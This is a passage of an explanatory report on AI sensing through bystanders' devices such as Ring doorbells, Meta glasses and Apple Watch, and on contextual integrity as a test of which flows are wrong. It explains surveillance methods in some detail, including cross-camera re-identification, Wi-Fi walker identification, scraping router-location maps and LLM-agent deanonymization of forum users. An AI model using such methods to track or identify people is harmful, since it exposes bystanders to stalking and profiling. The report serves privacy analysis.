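# Ambient AI Sensing Through Bystanders' Devices and the Limits of Individual Consent

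## What is AI sensing through other people's devices?

Ambient AI sensing uses cameras, microphones and radios in everyday objects to observe their surroundings, and software to interpret what they pick up. The objects are mostly consumer goods, such as doorbells, watches, glasses, phones and the small recorders that people put on meeting tables. For years most of what they picked up went unexamined, because somebody would have had to watch or listen to it. Image recognition, automatic transcription and language models have largely removed that limit. Software can now search a neighbourhood's video for one animal, or turn a lunch conversation into a few lines of notes, cheaply enough that companies bundle the service with the device.

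AI sensing through other people's devices always involves three parties. The device owner is the person who bought, wears or installed the device. The sensed person is anyone whose voice, image, movement or presence the device picks up. The operator is the company or body that runs the AI system behind it, as Amazon does for Ring doorbells. Devices often sense their own owners, so this report uses "bystander" for a sensed person who neither owns nor controls the device. These labels apply to one device at a time. A woman who appears on her neighbour's doorbell camera may have a doorbell of her own that films the neighbour.

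An operator's legal duties are mostly to the device's owner. The operator needs the owner to accept its terms, and perhaps to approve a further option in the settings, but it seldom needs anything from bystanders. The main exceptions are for recorded conversations and, in a few American states, measurements of the face or voice. European law takes a different approach.

In October 2025 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Amazon how Ring would get informed consent from passers-by, delivery workers and guests for Familiar Faces, its optional face-recognition feature. Amazon (2025) replied that customers agree to use its products lawfully, and that an in-app message reminds them that the law may require consent. It gave the same answer when asked how it notifies people who approach a house using the feature. It also said that non-owners who want a recording deleted should contact the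 device owner. This leaves consent to a homeowner who has no practical way of getting it from a courier on the step, let alone from a pedestrian across the road. Markey (2026) wrote back that people in front of the camera have "no comparable consent mechanism", which is a fair reading of Amazon's letter.

### A search across a neighbourhood's cameras

Operators have used owners' devices in at least four ways that affect bystanders: searching across many people's cameras, pooling uploads to train AI, recording for a single wearer, and having many phones report where things are. These arrangements differ in whether observations from different owners are combined and in what anyone can then learn from them.

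Ring's Search Party is the clearest working case of pooled sensing, which is searching or combining data from many owners' devices. Ring began rolling it out in September 2025. Anyone in the United States can start a search by reporting a lost dog in the Ring app, and Amazon no longer requires them to own a Ring camera. To guard against misuse, Ring limits the search to the area around the pet owner's home and shows the report to the neighbours.

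Ring's software then compares the missing dog with footage from outdoor cameras nearby. According to Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works*, it searches saved clips triggered by movement, not the live feed, so it can't search cameras whose owners don't pay for cloud storage. If the software finds a likely match, the camera owner gets an alert with a picture of the dog and the footage from her camera. She can ignore it, phone the neighbour, or share the clip, which then appears as a comment under the original report. The search expires after a few hours unless the pet owner renews it.

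Ring emphasizes that no clip reaches a neighbour unless the camera's owner chooses to share it, but by then the software has already searched the footage. Search Party is on by default and scans footage without asking permission each time, according to Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*, so an owner who has never opened the relevant menu takes part. Owners can turn the feature off for all their cameras or for individual ones, but the pedestrians they record have no say in either the scanning or the sharing.

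Ring states that Search Party does not use AI to identify people, and a match on a dog reveals little about the person walking it. Critics worry that an operator can now search the recordings of a whole neighbourhood at once. When Watch Duty, a nonprofit that tracks wildfires, reports a fire, Ring's software also checks the outdoor cameras in the area for smoke and flames. Searching for something else would require new software but no new hardware from homeowners.

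Search Party's benefit is real but so far modest. Amazon credits it with more than one reunion a day. In one case, a woman in Wichita found her dog within 15 minutes of starting from a neighbour's video, her only lead. Amazon also counted over a million reports of lost or found pets in the Ring app in a single year. Many of those reports never set off a search, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the feature resolves a very small share of cases. Amazon gives no estimate of how many of the dogs would have come home anyway.

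### The Super Bowl advertisement and the Flock partnership

Most Americans who know of Ring's Search Party probably learned of it from a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026, in which cameras throughout a neighbourhood track a lost dog. Viewers called it sinister, asked whether Ring would track people the same way, and said they would turn the feature off (Fortune, *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties nonprofit, wrote that it was easy to imagine Ring combining its face recognition with its neighbourhood search, though Ring had announced no such plan.

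Four days after the game, Ring and Flock Safety called off a partnership they had announced in October 2025. Flock runs one of the largest networks of automated licence-plate readers in the country, with cameras in thousands of communities that capture billions of plate photographs a month. The partnership would have connected Flock to Community Requests, the Ring feature through which police ask camera owners for video that may help an investigation. Ring (2026) said that the integration would have needed far more time and resources than expected, that it never launched, and that no customer's video went to Flock.

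Fortune noted that Search Party had no connection with Flock, and Ring did not mention the advertisement in its statement. Senator Markey's office (2026) nevertheless credited the public backlash. The timing supports this explanation, but neither company has confirmed it.

Community Requests remains available. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, police in Providence used it to appeal for footage, and within hours seven neighbours had sent 168 videos. According to Ring, one video revealed a new witness, who helped lead police to the suspect's vehicle. This is also pooled sensing, though detectives combine the footage by hand. The seven owners agreed to share their videos, but the passers-by who appeared in them did not. Nor could the owners set conditions on the passers-by's behalf, because, as Consumer Reports warns, a camera owner has no control over how long the police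 keep a video or what they do with it. Owners can limit the footage available to request by shortening the storage period, which is 180 days by default for subscribers, or by encrypting their videos, for which Amazon has announced a new method.

### Glasses, a watch and lost keys

Meta's AI glasses look much like ordinary Ray-Bans and contain a camera and microphones. A wearer can take a picture that stays on her phone, but if she asks Meta's assistant about what is in front of her, an image goes to Meta's servers. Meta has confirmed that it may train its AI on images and videos that wearers share with the assistant, and its handling of footage from the glasses has already led to lawsuits. Training is a secondary use, meaning a use other than the recording's original purpose. For example, a wearer may ask what a street sign means, and Meta may then use the picture to improve a model. Meta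 therefore collects pictures from many wearers, though it offers no way to search them for a particular person. Nobody asks the other people in these pictures for permission at any stage.

Apple (2026) announced the Apple Watch Series 12 on 9 September 2026. Its Siri Recap feature takes notes on the wearer's conversations through the day and turns them into short summaries. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) contrasted this with transcription gadgets that record entire conversations. Apple says the feature creates no recording. The watch holds sound in an isolated part of its chip and passes it, encrypted, to a similar compartment in the wearer's iPhone, where software transcribes and condenses the speech, after which the audio is gone.

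Some of the data briefly leave the wearer's devices. To summarize what five people said over dinner, the phone sends the condensed text, less than half the length of the full transcript, to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests, which writes the summary and returns it. Apple states that these servers store nothing and that its own staff cannot read what passes through them.

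Apple built some protections into Siri Recap for people near the wearer. The feature does not label speakers, and Apple tuned it to favour conversations that include the wearer over those of people walking by. Live Rewind, a companion feature that shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text, plays a chime even when the watch is on silent. Apple lists no such signal for Siri Recap, which can run all day, and *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) identifies this as the main drawback. Apple's remaining safeguard is a request that the wearer "consider those around you", so bystanders depend on the wearer's consideration, much as Amazon leaves them dependent on the homeowner's.

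Few bystanders can have encountered the feature yet. It reached software developers on 3 November, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026), and on 22 November *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) still listed it as coming. Apple is not offering it to anyone under 18 or, at first, in the European Union.

Apple's Find My network has located lost devices through strangers' phones since 2019, using almost no AI. An AirTag, a coin-sized tracker for belongings, sends out a short Bluetooth signal containing a public key, a code that can lock a message but not unlock it. When a stranger's iPhone comes within range, it works out its own position, locks that position with the key and uploads it to Apple, without the stranger noticing. Only the AirTag's owner has the matching private key, so nobody else, including Apple,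 can read the location. Popular Science likened Search Party to this network, except that AirTags report a location and cannot record video.

Find My shows that an operator can pool millions of devices and still learn almost nothing from them. But stalkers can misuse the network by, for example, slipping an AirTag into a woman's bag and following her through the phones of people she passes. iPhones and Android phones now warn people when an unfamiliar tracker is moving with them for this reason.

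### Ana's walk

Ana, a hypothetical pedestrian who lives in an American city, walks past twenty doorbell cameras to a clinic. Afterwards she sits in a pub with five friends. One wears a watch with Siri Recap switched on, and another wears camera glasses. Ana owns none of these devices and has not agreed to any of this sensing.

Ring's existing features can already be used on footage of a woman walking down a street. If a neighbour has reported a lost dog that afternoon, Ring's software may examine clips that show her. Familiar Faces can identify her by name, but only on the camera of an owner who has turned the feature on and tagged her, and the data stay within that owner's account. Police could try to reconstruct her walk by sending out a Community Request and comparing the footage they receive.

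In the pub, the watch may summarize Ana's account of the appointment in her friend's notes. Siri Recap won't attribute the words to her, but Apple acknowledges that a name spoken aloud may end up in the summary, and it does not list health among the kinds of sensitive information to be left out. The friend can save the summary and export it to another app. If the friend with the glasses asks Meta's assistant something about the table, a picture of Ana may go into training data. Ana also carries a device that senses for other people, since her iPhone may be reporting the location of a stranger's keys.

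No company is known to run a system that recognises Ana at the twelfth door, matches her with the face in the photograph, adds what she said in the pub and answers questions about her day. The missing step is linking, which means establishing that separate observations concern the same person. Ring could easily do this across its doorbells, because it already has face recognition and neighbourhood search and chooses to keep them apart. Linking what the watch records would be much harder, because Apple built Siri Recap so that Apple itself could not read the summaries, and the text would have to get out through the wearer. Linking the doorbells to the glasses would take an agreement between Amazon and Meta, or a court order.

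## What can a pool of devices learn that one device cannot?

A doorbell camera records each passer-by for a few seconds, but not where she came from or went next. Footage from other cameras can fill in the rest if software can match her across the recordings. Pooling can also produce measurements that no single device made. For instance, software can combine recordings of a voice from several microphones to work out where the speaker is sitting. Most of the evidence for these gains comes from laboratories and test collections, where conditions are simpler than on a street or in a pub.

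### Following one person from camera to camera

Computer-vision researchers call matching people across cameras person re-identification. The software is trained to turn images of the same person into similar lists of numbers. Given one picture of Ana, even without her name, it ranks the people in the other cameras' footage by how similar their lists are to hers and picks the closest match as its guess. If the guesses are right, the cameras' addresses and recording times give her route.

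*Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports a system whose first guess was right 87.7% of the time on CUHK03, a standard collection of test images. But software that started from one doorbell and had an independent 87.7% chance of finding Ana at each of the other nineteen would get all nineteen right only about 8% of the time. A real operator could do better because it would also know when each clip was filmed. Walking 50 metres to the next doorbell takes about 35 seconds at an ordinary pace, so a lookalike who appears there after ten seconds can't be Ana.

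In other respects the tests are easier than a street. They normally guarantee that the person appears somewhere in the other footage, but real pedestrians turn off or go indoors, and the system still ranks somebody first when the right person is absent. Severe changes in lighting can also cause wrong matches. *Thinking Before Matching* shows an older system whose first choice after such a change was the dark silhouette of a different person on a bicycle.

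Clothes are a bigger obstacle. Most standard tests assume that people keep the same outfit, and the software relies heavily on the outfit to match them. Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, improve on earlier methods for people who change clothes but still call the problem open. A system that follows Ana's coat all afternoon may lose her the next morning. The collections for studying this are also small. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes four, with between 152 and 1,121 people, and the largest comes from 17 outdoor cameras. One of the four, VC-Clothes, uses characters from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The system in *Thinking Before Matching* scored 90.2% on it, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform on a real street in bad weather.

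People's faces stay the same when they change coats, so faces are the most likely way to link someone's walk on Tuesday with their walk on Thursday. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) photographed 70 volunteers with phones, then filmed them outdoors from up to 100 metres away in two sessions several weeks apart. With a zoom lens, four leading face-recognition models missed between 0.4% and 2.5% of genuine matches. Without the zoom, a face at 100 metres was about 18 by 22 pixels. The best result from a ground-floor camera without the zoom was about 80% of genuine matches, using 40 video frames per person. From a third-floor camera, the models had equal error rates of 37% to 44%. The equal error rate is the error rate when software is set to accept strangers as often as it rejects the right person, and random guessing would give 50%.

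A doorbell is closer to the easy end of this range, since a face three metres from the ground-floor camera filled about 450 by 520 pixels. But the volunteers in the sharp zoom pictures had stopped and turned to face the camera, which pedestrians rarely do for a stranger's doorbell.

Even accurate face matching produces false matches when the pool is large. Suppose each of the twenty doorbells films 500 people in a day. Of those 10,000 sightings, 20 are of Ana. Software set to accept one stranger in a thousand would return about ten strangers along with her. Timing would rule out some of them, though less reliably where cameras are far apart, because a person can do many things in two minutes off camera.

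Where the face is hidden or too small, researchers add body shape and gait (how a person walks). *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) trains a separate model for each and combines them with face recognition, using footage that a US intelligence research agency collected for this purpose. Komaty and colleagues also recorded gait, and moved the ground-level camera between sessions because a walk looks different from another angle. Doorbell cameras on a street likewise record people from different angles.

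### Several microphones in one room

A voice assistant processes sound continuously to catch its wake word, as Iravantchi, Emami-Naeini and Sample explain in *SoK*, a review of research on privacy and sensors. A room can therefore contain several live microphones that belong to different people. One microphone picks up what people say, but several together can also locate each speaker, because a voice reaches the nearest microphone first.

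Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if Ana sits 1 metre from one phone and 1.8 metres from another, her voice reaches the second phone about 2.3 milliseconds after the first. This delay narrows her position to a hyperbola, the curve of all points 0.8 metres closer to the first phone than to the second. A third phone gives another curve, and Ana is where the two cross.

The same delays help separate people who talk at once. Software shifts each recording by its delay for Ana's seat and adds the recordings together. The copies of her words line up and reinforce one another, while speech from the other seats stays out of step and partly cancels. The software can then do the same for each of the other seats.

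All of this depends on the devices agreeing about the time. A clock error of 1 millisecond shifts the difference in distance by 34 centimetres. How much that matters depends on the layout:

- With two phones 2 metres apart and Ana on the line between them, the estimate moves by 17 centimetres, which leaves her in her own chair.
- If she sits 3 metres away, facing the midpoint between the phones, the error turns her bearing by about 10 degrees and puts her half a metre to one side, perhaps in her neighbour's chair.
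- With phones only 20 centimetres apart the method fails, because sound crosses that gap in 0.6 milliseconds, less than the error itself.

Separating voices requires even more precise timing. A 1,000-hertz tone, well within the range of speech, completes a cycle every millisecond, so an error of half a millisecond aligns the peaks of one recording with the troughs of the other and cancels the voice the software is meant to strengthen.

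Independent devices don't keep time this well. If two clocks differ in rate by 20 parts per million, an ordinary figure for cheap quartz, they drift a millisecond apart in 50 seconds and 72 milliseconds apart in an hour, which is about 25 metres of sound travel. Devices that cooperate can correct this by exchanging chirps. If sound takes time *t* to travel between phones A and B, and B's clock is ahead by *e*, a chirp from A to B appears to take *t* + *e*, and one from B to A appears to take *t* − *e*. The average of the two is the travel time, and half the difference is the clock error.

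Chirping only works if one operator controls the devices or their makers agree on a method. The operator also needs the audio itself. Apple's Siri Recap keeps only a written summary, which loses the delays, whereas a meeting recorder that uploads whole conversations preserves them. A noisy pub is harder still, because hard walls reflect each voice several times and people move about. The method is much more likely to work with microphones around a quiet meeting table than with six watches at a bar.

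### Wi-Fi and people who carry no device

Ana could leave her phone at home and still affect the Wi-Fi signals in a café, because human bodies reflect and absorb them. Modern routers measure these effects. To aim its signal, a router regularly sends a test transmission to each connected device, and the device broadcasts a short, unencrypted report of how it arrived. Anyone within range can record these reports with an ordinary Wi-Fi card, without the network's password. Each customer's laptop measures the signal from a different seat, so one eavesdropper can collect measurements from all of those positions.

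In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) tested whether these replies reveal who is walking past. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they asked 197 people to walk through a Wi-Fi field at a normal pace, 20 times in each direction. The participants also walked fast, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. Receivers recorded them from four positions, one of them in the next room. Technical faults left usable replies for only 161 people.

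The researchers trained a simple neural network on 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the rest. It identified the walker 99.5% of the time, against 0.6% for guessing. It also remained reliable on the other walking styles, which were not in its training data. To check whether it had learned some quirk of the session instead of the person, they tested it on recordings of the empty room from just before each session. Even with two guesses, it identified the participant before or after only 2.3% of the time.

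The 99.5% holds for one room and one arrangement of equipment. When the researchers trained the network on one receiver position and tested it on the others, accuracy fell below 5%. It passed 25% only between two receivers that stood in the same spot at different heights. A Wi-Fi recording of Ana in one café would be close to useless for finding her in another, whereas a photograph of her face would still work there. A pool of routers could follow her across a city by this method only if the network had been trained to recognize her separately at each one.

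The network also chose only among people it had been trained on, so the study does not show how it would handle a stranger. Participants, whose average age was 23, wore no skirts, baggy clothes or heels. The researchers left open how well the network would work after furniture was moved or months had passed.

They have a narrower and more plausible threat in mind. A café's network could learn Ana's walk on days when her phone identifies her, then recognize her on the day she leaves the phone at home to go to a protest. They found no easy defence, because asking for replies less often barely reduced accuracy and encrypting the replies would mean changing the Wi-Fi standard.

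### Phones that map other people's routers

Apple and Google already run crowd-sourced positioning at full scale. Every Wi-Fi router broadcasts an identifying number that, on most models, never changes. Phones with a GPS fix report the numbers they detect to Apple or Google, which uses the reports to map the routers. A phone indoors, where GPS is weak, can then find its position by looking up the routers around it. A neighbour's iPhone will put a router on Apple's map even if the router's owner takes no part and owns nothing made by Apple.

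Rye and Levin (2024), in *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems*, showed that an outsider could use such a map to locate more than two billion routers in a year. Apple's service answered anyone, even without an account or an Apple device, and returned up to 400 nearby routers along with the one requested. Rye and Levin guessed router addresses by trying about 16,000 random numbers under each prefix that the standards body assigns to manufacturers, then used every hit to collect its neighbours.

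Repeating the queries showed which routers had moved or gone offline. After Israel cut power to Gaza in October 2023, only 28% of the tracked routers there were still on the map at the end of the month, compared with 76% of a comparison group in Tel Aviv. Repeated queries could also expose an individual's new address. A violent ex-partner who wrote down a router's number before a woman moved out with it could query that number until it appeared at her new home.

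After Rye and Levin told the companies about their findings, Apple began to honour an opt-out, which owners use by adding "_nomap" to the end of their network's name. According to 9to5Mac, Apple also said it would limit how often anyone could query the database. SpaceX was already giving its Starlink routers changing numbers. GL.iNet, which makes travel routers, told the researchers that it had no plans to do the same.

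The underlying exposure remained. In *Buy it Now, Track Me Later*, Su, Levin and colleagues (2025) ran text-recognition software over eBay photographs of second-hand routers, whose labels often show the number. They located 13,000 of these routers both before and after sale, in many cases exposing the seller's and the buyer's addresses. In *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, Leith (2026) still saw Apple return 400 nearby routers in a single reply. But he measured the traffic of one old iPhone 8, so his result doesn't settle whether a stranger could still copy the whole map.

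Apple has a respectable reason for not requiring a login, even though one would lock strangers out of its map. *SoK* (Laouar, Lachat and colleagues, 2026), a review of nine location systems, points out that an account would let the operator tie each lookup to a person and track that person over time. The review also found that people who use the location services on iPhones, most Android phones and Windows computers cannot refuse to contribute to the map.

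Laouar and colleagues also describe a limit to the privacy of Apple's Find My network. When an iPhone passes somebody's lost keys, it sends a report whose location Apple can't decrypt. But the iPhone often asks Apple for its own position just before it sends the report, and both messages carry an internet address and a time. By matching them, Apple could infer where the keys were, and from several reports it could infer whose belongings were near each other. The review offers no evidence that Apple does this.

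### From fragments to a name

A route or a photograph becomes far more revealing once it has a name attached. In 2024 two Harvard students showed how easy attaching one had become, with a project called I-XRAY. As Collins recounts in *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (2026), they photographed strangers with Meta's glasses, ran the faces through PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of the same face online, and looked up the results in public databases. They found names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses, and confirmed several by talking to the people. The glasses supplied only a picture, and the identification came from a pool of photographs and records that other people had put online. Collins gives no count of failures, so the demonstration shows that the method works on some strangers but not on how many.

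Language models can do something similar with text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each user's comments, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to find the person. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and mostly declined to answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, for work that might take a human investigator hours.

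In a separate test without web search, the researchers matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. Software first shortlisted profiles with similar content, and a language model then reasoned about which one fitted. With 99% of matches correct, shortlisting alone identified 4.4% of users, and adding the reasoning step raised this to 45.1%. An older technique that relied on structured data identified 0.1%. The language model method did much worse at linking Reddit users across different film forums, finding 2.8% at the same precision, apparently because people reveal less about themselves when they discuss films than when they discuss their careers.

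Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these forum users were easier targets than most, since somebody who links her own LinkedIn page probably isn't trying to hide. The closest the study comes to a pub conversation is a set of interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent identified 9 of the 33 who talked about their past research, and got 2 wrong. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand. Scientists also publish papers that match the projects they describe, while most people's pub conversations have no matching public record.

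A pool of devices would also supply clues about where and when a person was. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone records. A language model might use a few remarks from a conversation to narrow the speaker to a dozen people, and a single sighting on a doorbell camera could then identify which of them it was.

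### What a pool could infer about Ana

No single device owner learns much about Ana's afternoon. The neighbour at the twelfth door has a clip of a woman in a coat. Someone opposite the clinic has a clip of her going in, but probably doesn't know who she is. Her friends know her name and whatever she chose to tell them about the appointment. The friend with the glasses has a picture of everyone at the table.

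If one operator held all of this and could link it, the doorbells would show her route, when she entered the clinic and, if a camera faced the door, when she left. Several weeks of clips might show that she goes every second Thursday, which she may have told nobody. The route would probably start at her front door, and her address could easily be linked to her name. Leith notes that a person's location at night and during the day usually reveals where she lives and works, and that a visit to a clinic can reveal something about her health.

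The pool could also undo a protection that works well on a single watch. Siri Recap doesn't label speakers, so a summary that mentions an appointment doesn't identify which of the six people at the table had it. The doorbells would show that one of them had just come from a clinic's building. If a dentist and an accountant share that building, the summary might show which of the three she had visited. Combining the two sources would require the friend to export the summary to an app whose operator could read it.

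Much could go wrong. If some owners didn't pay to store their clips, the pool might lose track of Ana two streets short of the clinic. Matching errors also accumulate. If the match between the woman at the clinic and the woman at Ana's front door is 90% likely to be right, and so is the match between the woman at the door and the face in the pub, the chance that both are right is only 81%, assuming the errors are independent.

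The other evidence might not expose a mistake either. If the software confused Ana with a woman in a similar coat who went into a fertility clinic, it would attach that visit to Ana's name. Her friend's notes, which accurately mention an appointment that afternoon, would then seem to confirm the visit.

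## Which flows of information does contextual integrity count as wrong?

Helen Nissenbaum devised contextual integrity for cases like Ana's walk, where everyone who saw her was entitled to look. If privacy depended only on separating private places from public ones, the pool would do nothing wrong, because nobody looked into her home or opened her post. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum discussed closed-circuit cameras and loyalty cards, and argued that surveillance in public can violate a right to privacy even when it records nothing hidden.

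Helen Nissenbaum's theory starts from the claim that every part of social life has norms about information. Patients describe symptoms to doctors and citizens report earnings to the tax office, and neither group expects the details to reach a neighbour. "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004) distinguishes norms of appropriateness, which govern what people may reveal in a given setting, from norms of distribution, which govern where the information may go next. A flow that breaks either kind of norm violates contextual integrity.

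In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum defined these norms more exactly. Each one specifies five parameters of a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person it is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which it is passed on). People are identified by their roles, such as "doctor" or "employer", rather than as individuals. The norms belong to contexts, by which she means spheres of life such as health care, friendship or education, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. Changing one parameter can make a proper flow improper. For example, a patient can properly tell her doctor about a symptom in confidence, but it would be improper for the same information to end up in her employer's files.

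Here are the five parameters for a neighbour who sees Ana from his front door and for an operator that links twenty doorbell clips of her.

| Parameter | Neighbour at his door | Pool that links twenty sightings |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana, by walking past in plain view | Twenty device owners, through their cameras |
| Recipient | One neighbour | The operator, and whoever may search its system |
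| Subject | Ana, as a passer-by | Ana, as someone the software follows from door to door |
| Type of information | She passed at ten past two in a grey coat | Her route, her timing and her visit to the clinic |
| Transmission principle | Reciprocity: she can see him looking | The owners accept the operator's terms, and Ana gets no notice |

Four parameters change outright. The subject is still Ana, but in a different role. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, notes that even a single camera removes reciprocity, since people in view can no longer see who is watching them. She also contrasts a shopping cart that ten people glance into on ten occasions with one whose contents a single company records and stores. The contrast is sharper in Ana's case because her route exists only in the pooled data. Twenty neighbours could reconstruct it from memory only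 by meeting and comparing what they saw.

*Privacy in Context* gives nine steps for judging a new practice. An evaluator describes the practice as a set of information flows, identifies the context, the people involved and the transmission principles, and compares the flows with the context's established norms. Any departure from those norms is a prima facie violation, meaning that the practice is wrong unless somebody can justify it. The evaluator then weighs the practice's effects on autonomy, justice and the distribution of power, considers whether it helps or hinders the purposes of the context, and recommends for or against it.

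Those purposes can favour secrecy or disclosure. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's. She also accepts, to protect health, that doctors should report certain diseases to public health officials whether or not the patient agrees. A pool that showed who had entered a clinic could keep patients away even if the clinic never leaked a name.

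Ring's Search Party does better on this test than the linked pool. One neighbour chooses to share a clip of a lost dog with another, much as people have always knocked on a door to say they had seen the animal. Contextual integrity is less useful for assessing the critics' worry about what else the software could search for, because a capability that isn't used doesn't send information to anyone.

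### Consent as one condition among many

In this scheme, consent is one possible value of one parameter, the transmission principle. Nissenbaum's other examples include confidentiality, reciprocity, need, entitlement, legal compulsion and sale. The US Constitution's warrant requirement is another, since it makes the flow of information to the police depend on a judge's approval.

A flow can therefore be proper without the subject's consent, as with tax returns, and consent does not always make a flow proper. Secret ballots, for example, would protect voters from threats less well if a voter could agree to let somebody watch her vote. Nissenbaum also notes that when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data, people objected to the recipient and its plan to manipulate voters as well as to the missing consent. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to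 Privacy Online*, had already called for substantive limits on what websites may collect and share, because even with clearer consent forms, people would still have to understand every relevant fact.

Small changes in the conditions of a flow can also matter. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of older adults and voice assistants, describes a participant who objected to sending information to her doctor through the assistant because the doctor would have to listen to it, but who accepted sending the same information in writing. Similarly, an operator that cannot get a pedestrian's consent could meet some other condition, such as erasing unmatched clips within minutes or releasing a route only under a warrant.

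Because each norm has fixed parts, a computer can check whether a flow obeys it. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a paper Nissenbaum co-wrote, translated part of the theory into temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what happened earlier or must happen later. In their model, agents hold roles and send one another messages about a subject. A positive norm permits a message if certain conditions hold, and a negative norm forbids it unless certain conditions hold. With positive norms P₁, P₂ and so on, and negative norms N₁, N₂ and so on, a context allows a message when

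(P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

is true. At least one positive norm must permit the message, and it must satisfy all the negative ones.

Nissenbaum cites an American medical-privacy rule under which a clinic may show a patient her psychotherapy notes only if her psychiatrist has approved. In the model this is a negative norm. If a clinic sends a patient her own psychotherapy notes, the psychiatrist's approval must appear earlier in the log. Consent works the same way, as an earlier message from the person the information is about. Barth and colleagues expressed provisions of US laws on medical, financial and children's data in this form. Somebody still has to decide what the norms are, and nobody has done so for a street full of doorbell cameras.

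### An inferred fact that nobody sent

The norms in that model apply when somebody sends a message, but nobody sent the operator a message saying that Ana visits a clinic every second Thursday. Nissenbaum illustrates the problem with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him had admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been the first person to confess to him. Neither remark alone gives the secret away, but anyone who heard both now knows that the guest admitted to a murder.

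Nissenbaum calls this a move up a data food chain, in which people derive higher-order facts from lower-order ones. Her best-known example is the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to infer which customers were pregnant. Companies defend such inferences by arguing that they obtained the data lawfully and may draw whatever conclusions they like from it.

She rejects the assumption that the rules for raw data also govern what is inferred from it. Someone may be happy for a fitness app to have her weight and step count. If an insurer acquires those records and uses them to predict heart disease, the prediction is health information, and the norms for health information apply however the insurer arrived at it. By this reasoning Ana's visits are health information, although each clip used to infer them shows only a woman on a pavement. The operator has learned about the visits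 without being her doctor, her friend or anyone else she would expect to know about them.

Restrictions on sensitive conclusions can also be extended to the data behind them. Americans came to accept limits on the use of Social Security numbers once it was clear that the numbers enabled identity fraud. Nissenbaum compares this to fertilizer, which US authorities proposed to regulate in 2011 because terrorists had made bombs from it. By the same argument, clips from a camera opposite a clinic might need tighter rules than clips from one opposite a car park, even before anyone has analysed either. It is hard to know where to stop, since almost any record can reveal something sensitive when combined with others.

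Nissenbaum admits that raw signals such as mouse clicks, motion readings and bare coordinates, which she calls data primitives, engage no privacy norms, because norms concern kinds of information that people understand. Contextual integrity therefore gives no basis for counting flows of these signals as wrong. The Wi-Fi replies used to identify walkers in Karlsruhe fit this description well, since hardly anyone in a café knows that they exist. Nissenbaum recalls a maker of building controls who saw no privacy issue in readings of temperature, light and motion, although such readings can show where people are.

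Nissenbaum once believed that judging flows case by case would protect privacy well enough. By 2019 she thought this approach was "overwhelmed by the scale of the shadow data universe". She offered principles rather than a full solution. Under these principles, companies should let others inspect how they infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, and they should have to show that the results do no harm, including to people about whom the software draws false conclusions. Ana, with a stranger's visit to a fertility clinic recorded under her name, would be one of those people.

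Contextual integrity also has a gap in how it handles secondary use. When Meta trains a model on a picture that a wearer submitted with a question, Meta already has the picture, so the sender, recipient, subject and type of information all stay the same. An evaluator could object that the wearer shared the picture only to get an answer, but this stretches the transmission principle from a condition on passing information into a condition on using it. Anupam Datta, one of the computer scientists behind the 2006 model, has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter, and in 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was increasingly persuaded.

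### What 761 Americans accepted

Applying the theory requires knowing what the norms are, and researchers often use surveys to find out. *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 761 people in the United States about information that smart-home devices collect on bystanders. Each participant imagined being the device owner or the bystander in one of four situations: sharing a rented home, staying overnight with a friend, renting through Airbnb, or doing domestic work. The device was a camera, a speaker or a door lock in a common area of the home. The owner had either explained what the device did with data, only mentioned the device, or said nothing about it.

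Participants then rated how acceptable it would be to share the bystander's data on a five-point scale. The questions varied the format of the data, the recipient (five kinds) and the purpose (seven kinds), and produced 33,674 ratings.

Recipient and purpose affected the study's ratings most. Compared with sharing with the device owner, the odds of a more favourable rating were 82% lower for sharing with the owner's friends, family and neighbours, 77% lower for employees of a third-party company, and 59% lower for the government or the manufacturer's employees. These are changes in odds, not in the share of people who approved, so an 82% drop would turn an even chance of a favourable rating into about a 15% chance.

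Compared with the purpose of keeping people in the home safe, the odds were 82% lower for monitoring work, 79% lower for product recommendations, 75% lower for sharing a memory, 68% lower for enforcing house rules, and 50% lower for fixing or improving the device. Only helping to investigate a crime had higher odds than safety, by 77%. The type of device and data had smaller effects. Speaker data had 43% lower odds than camera data, and usage logs had 19% higher odds than audio, while audio and video did not differ significantly.

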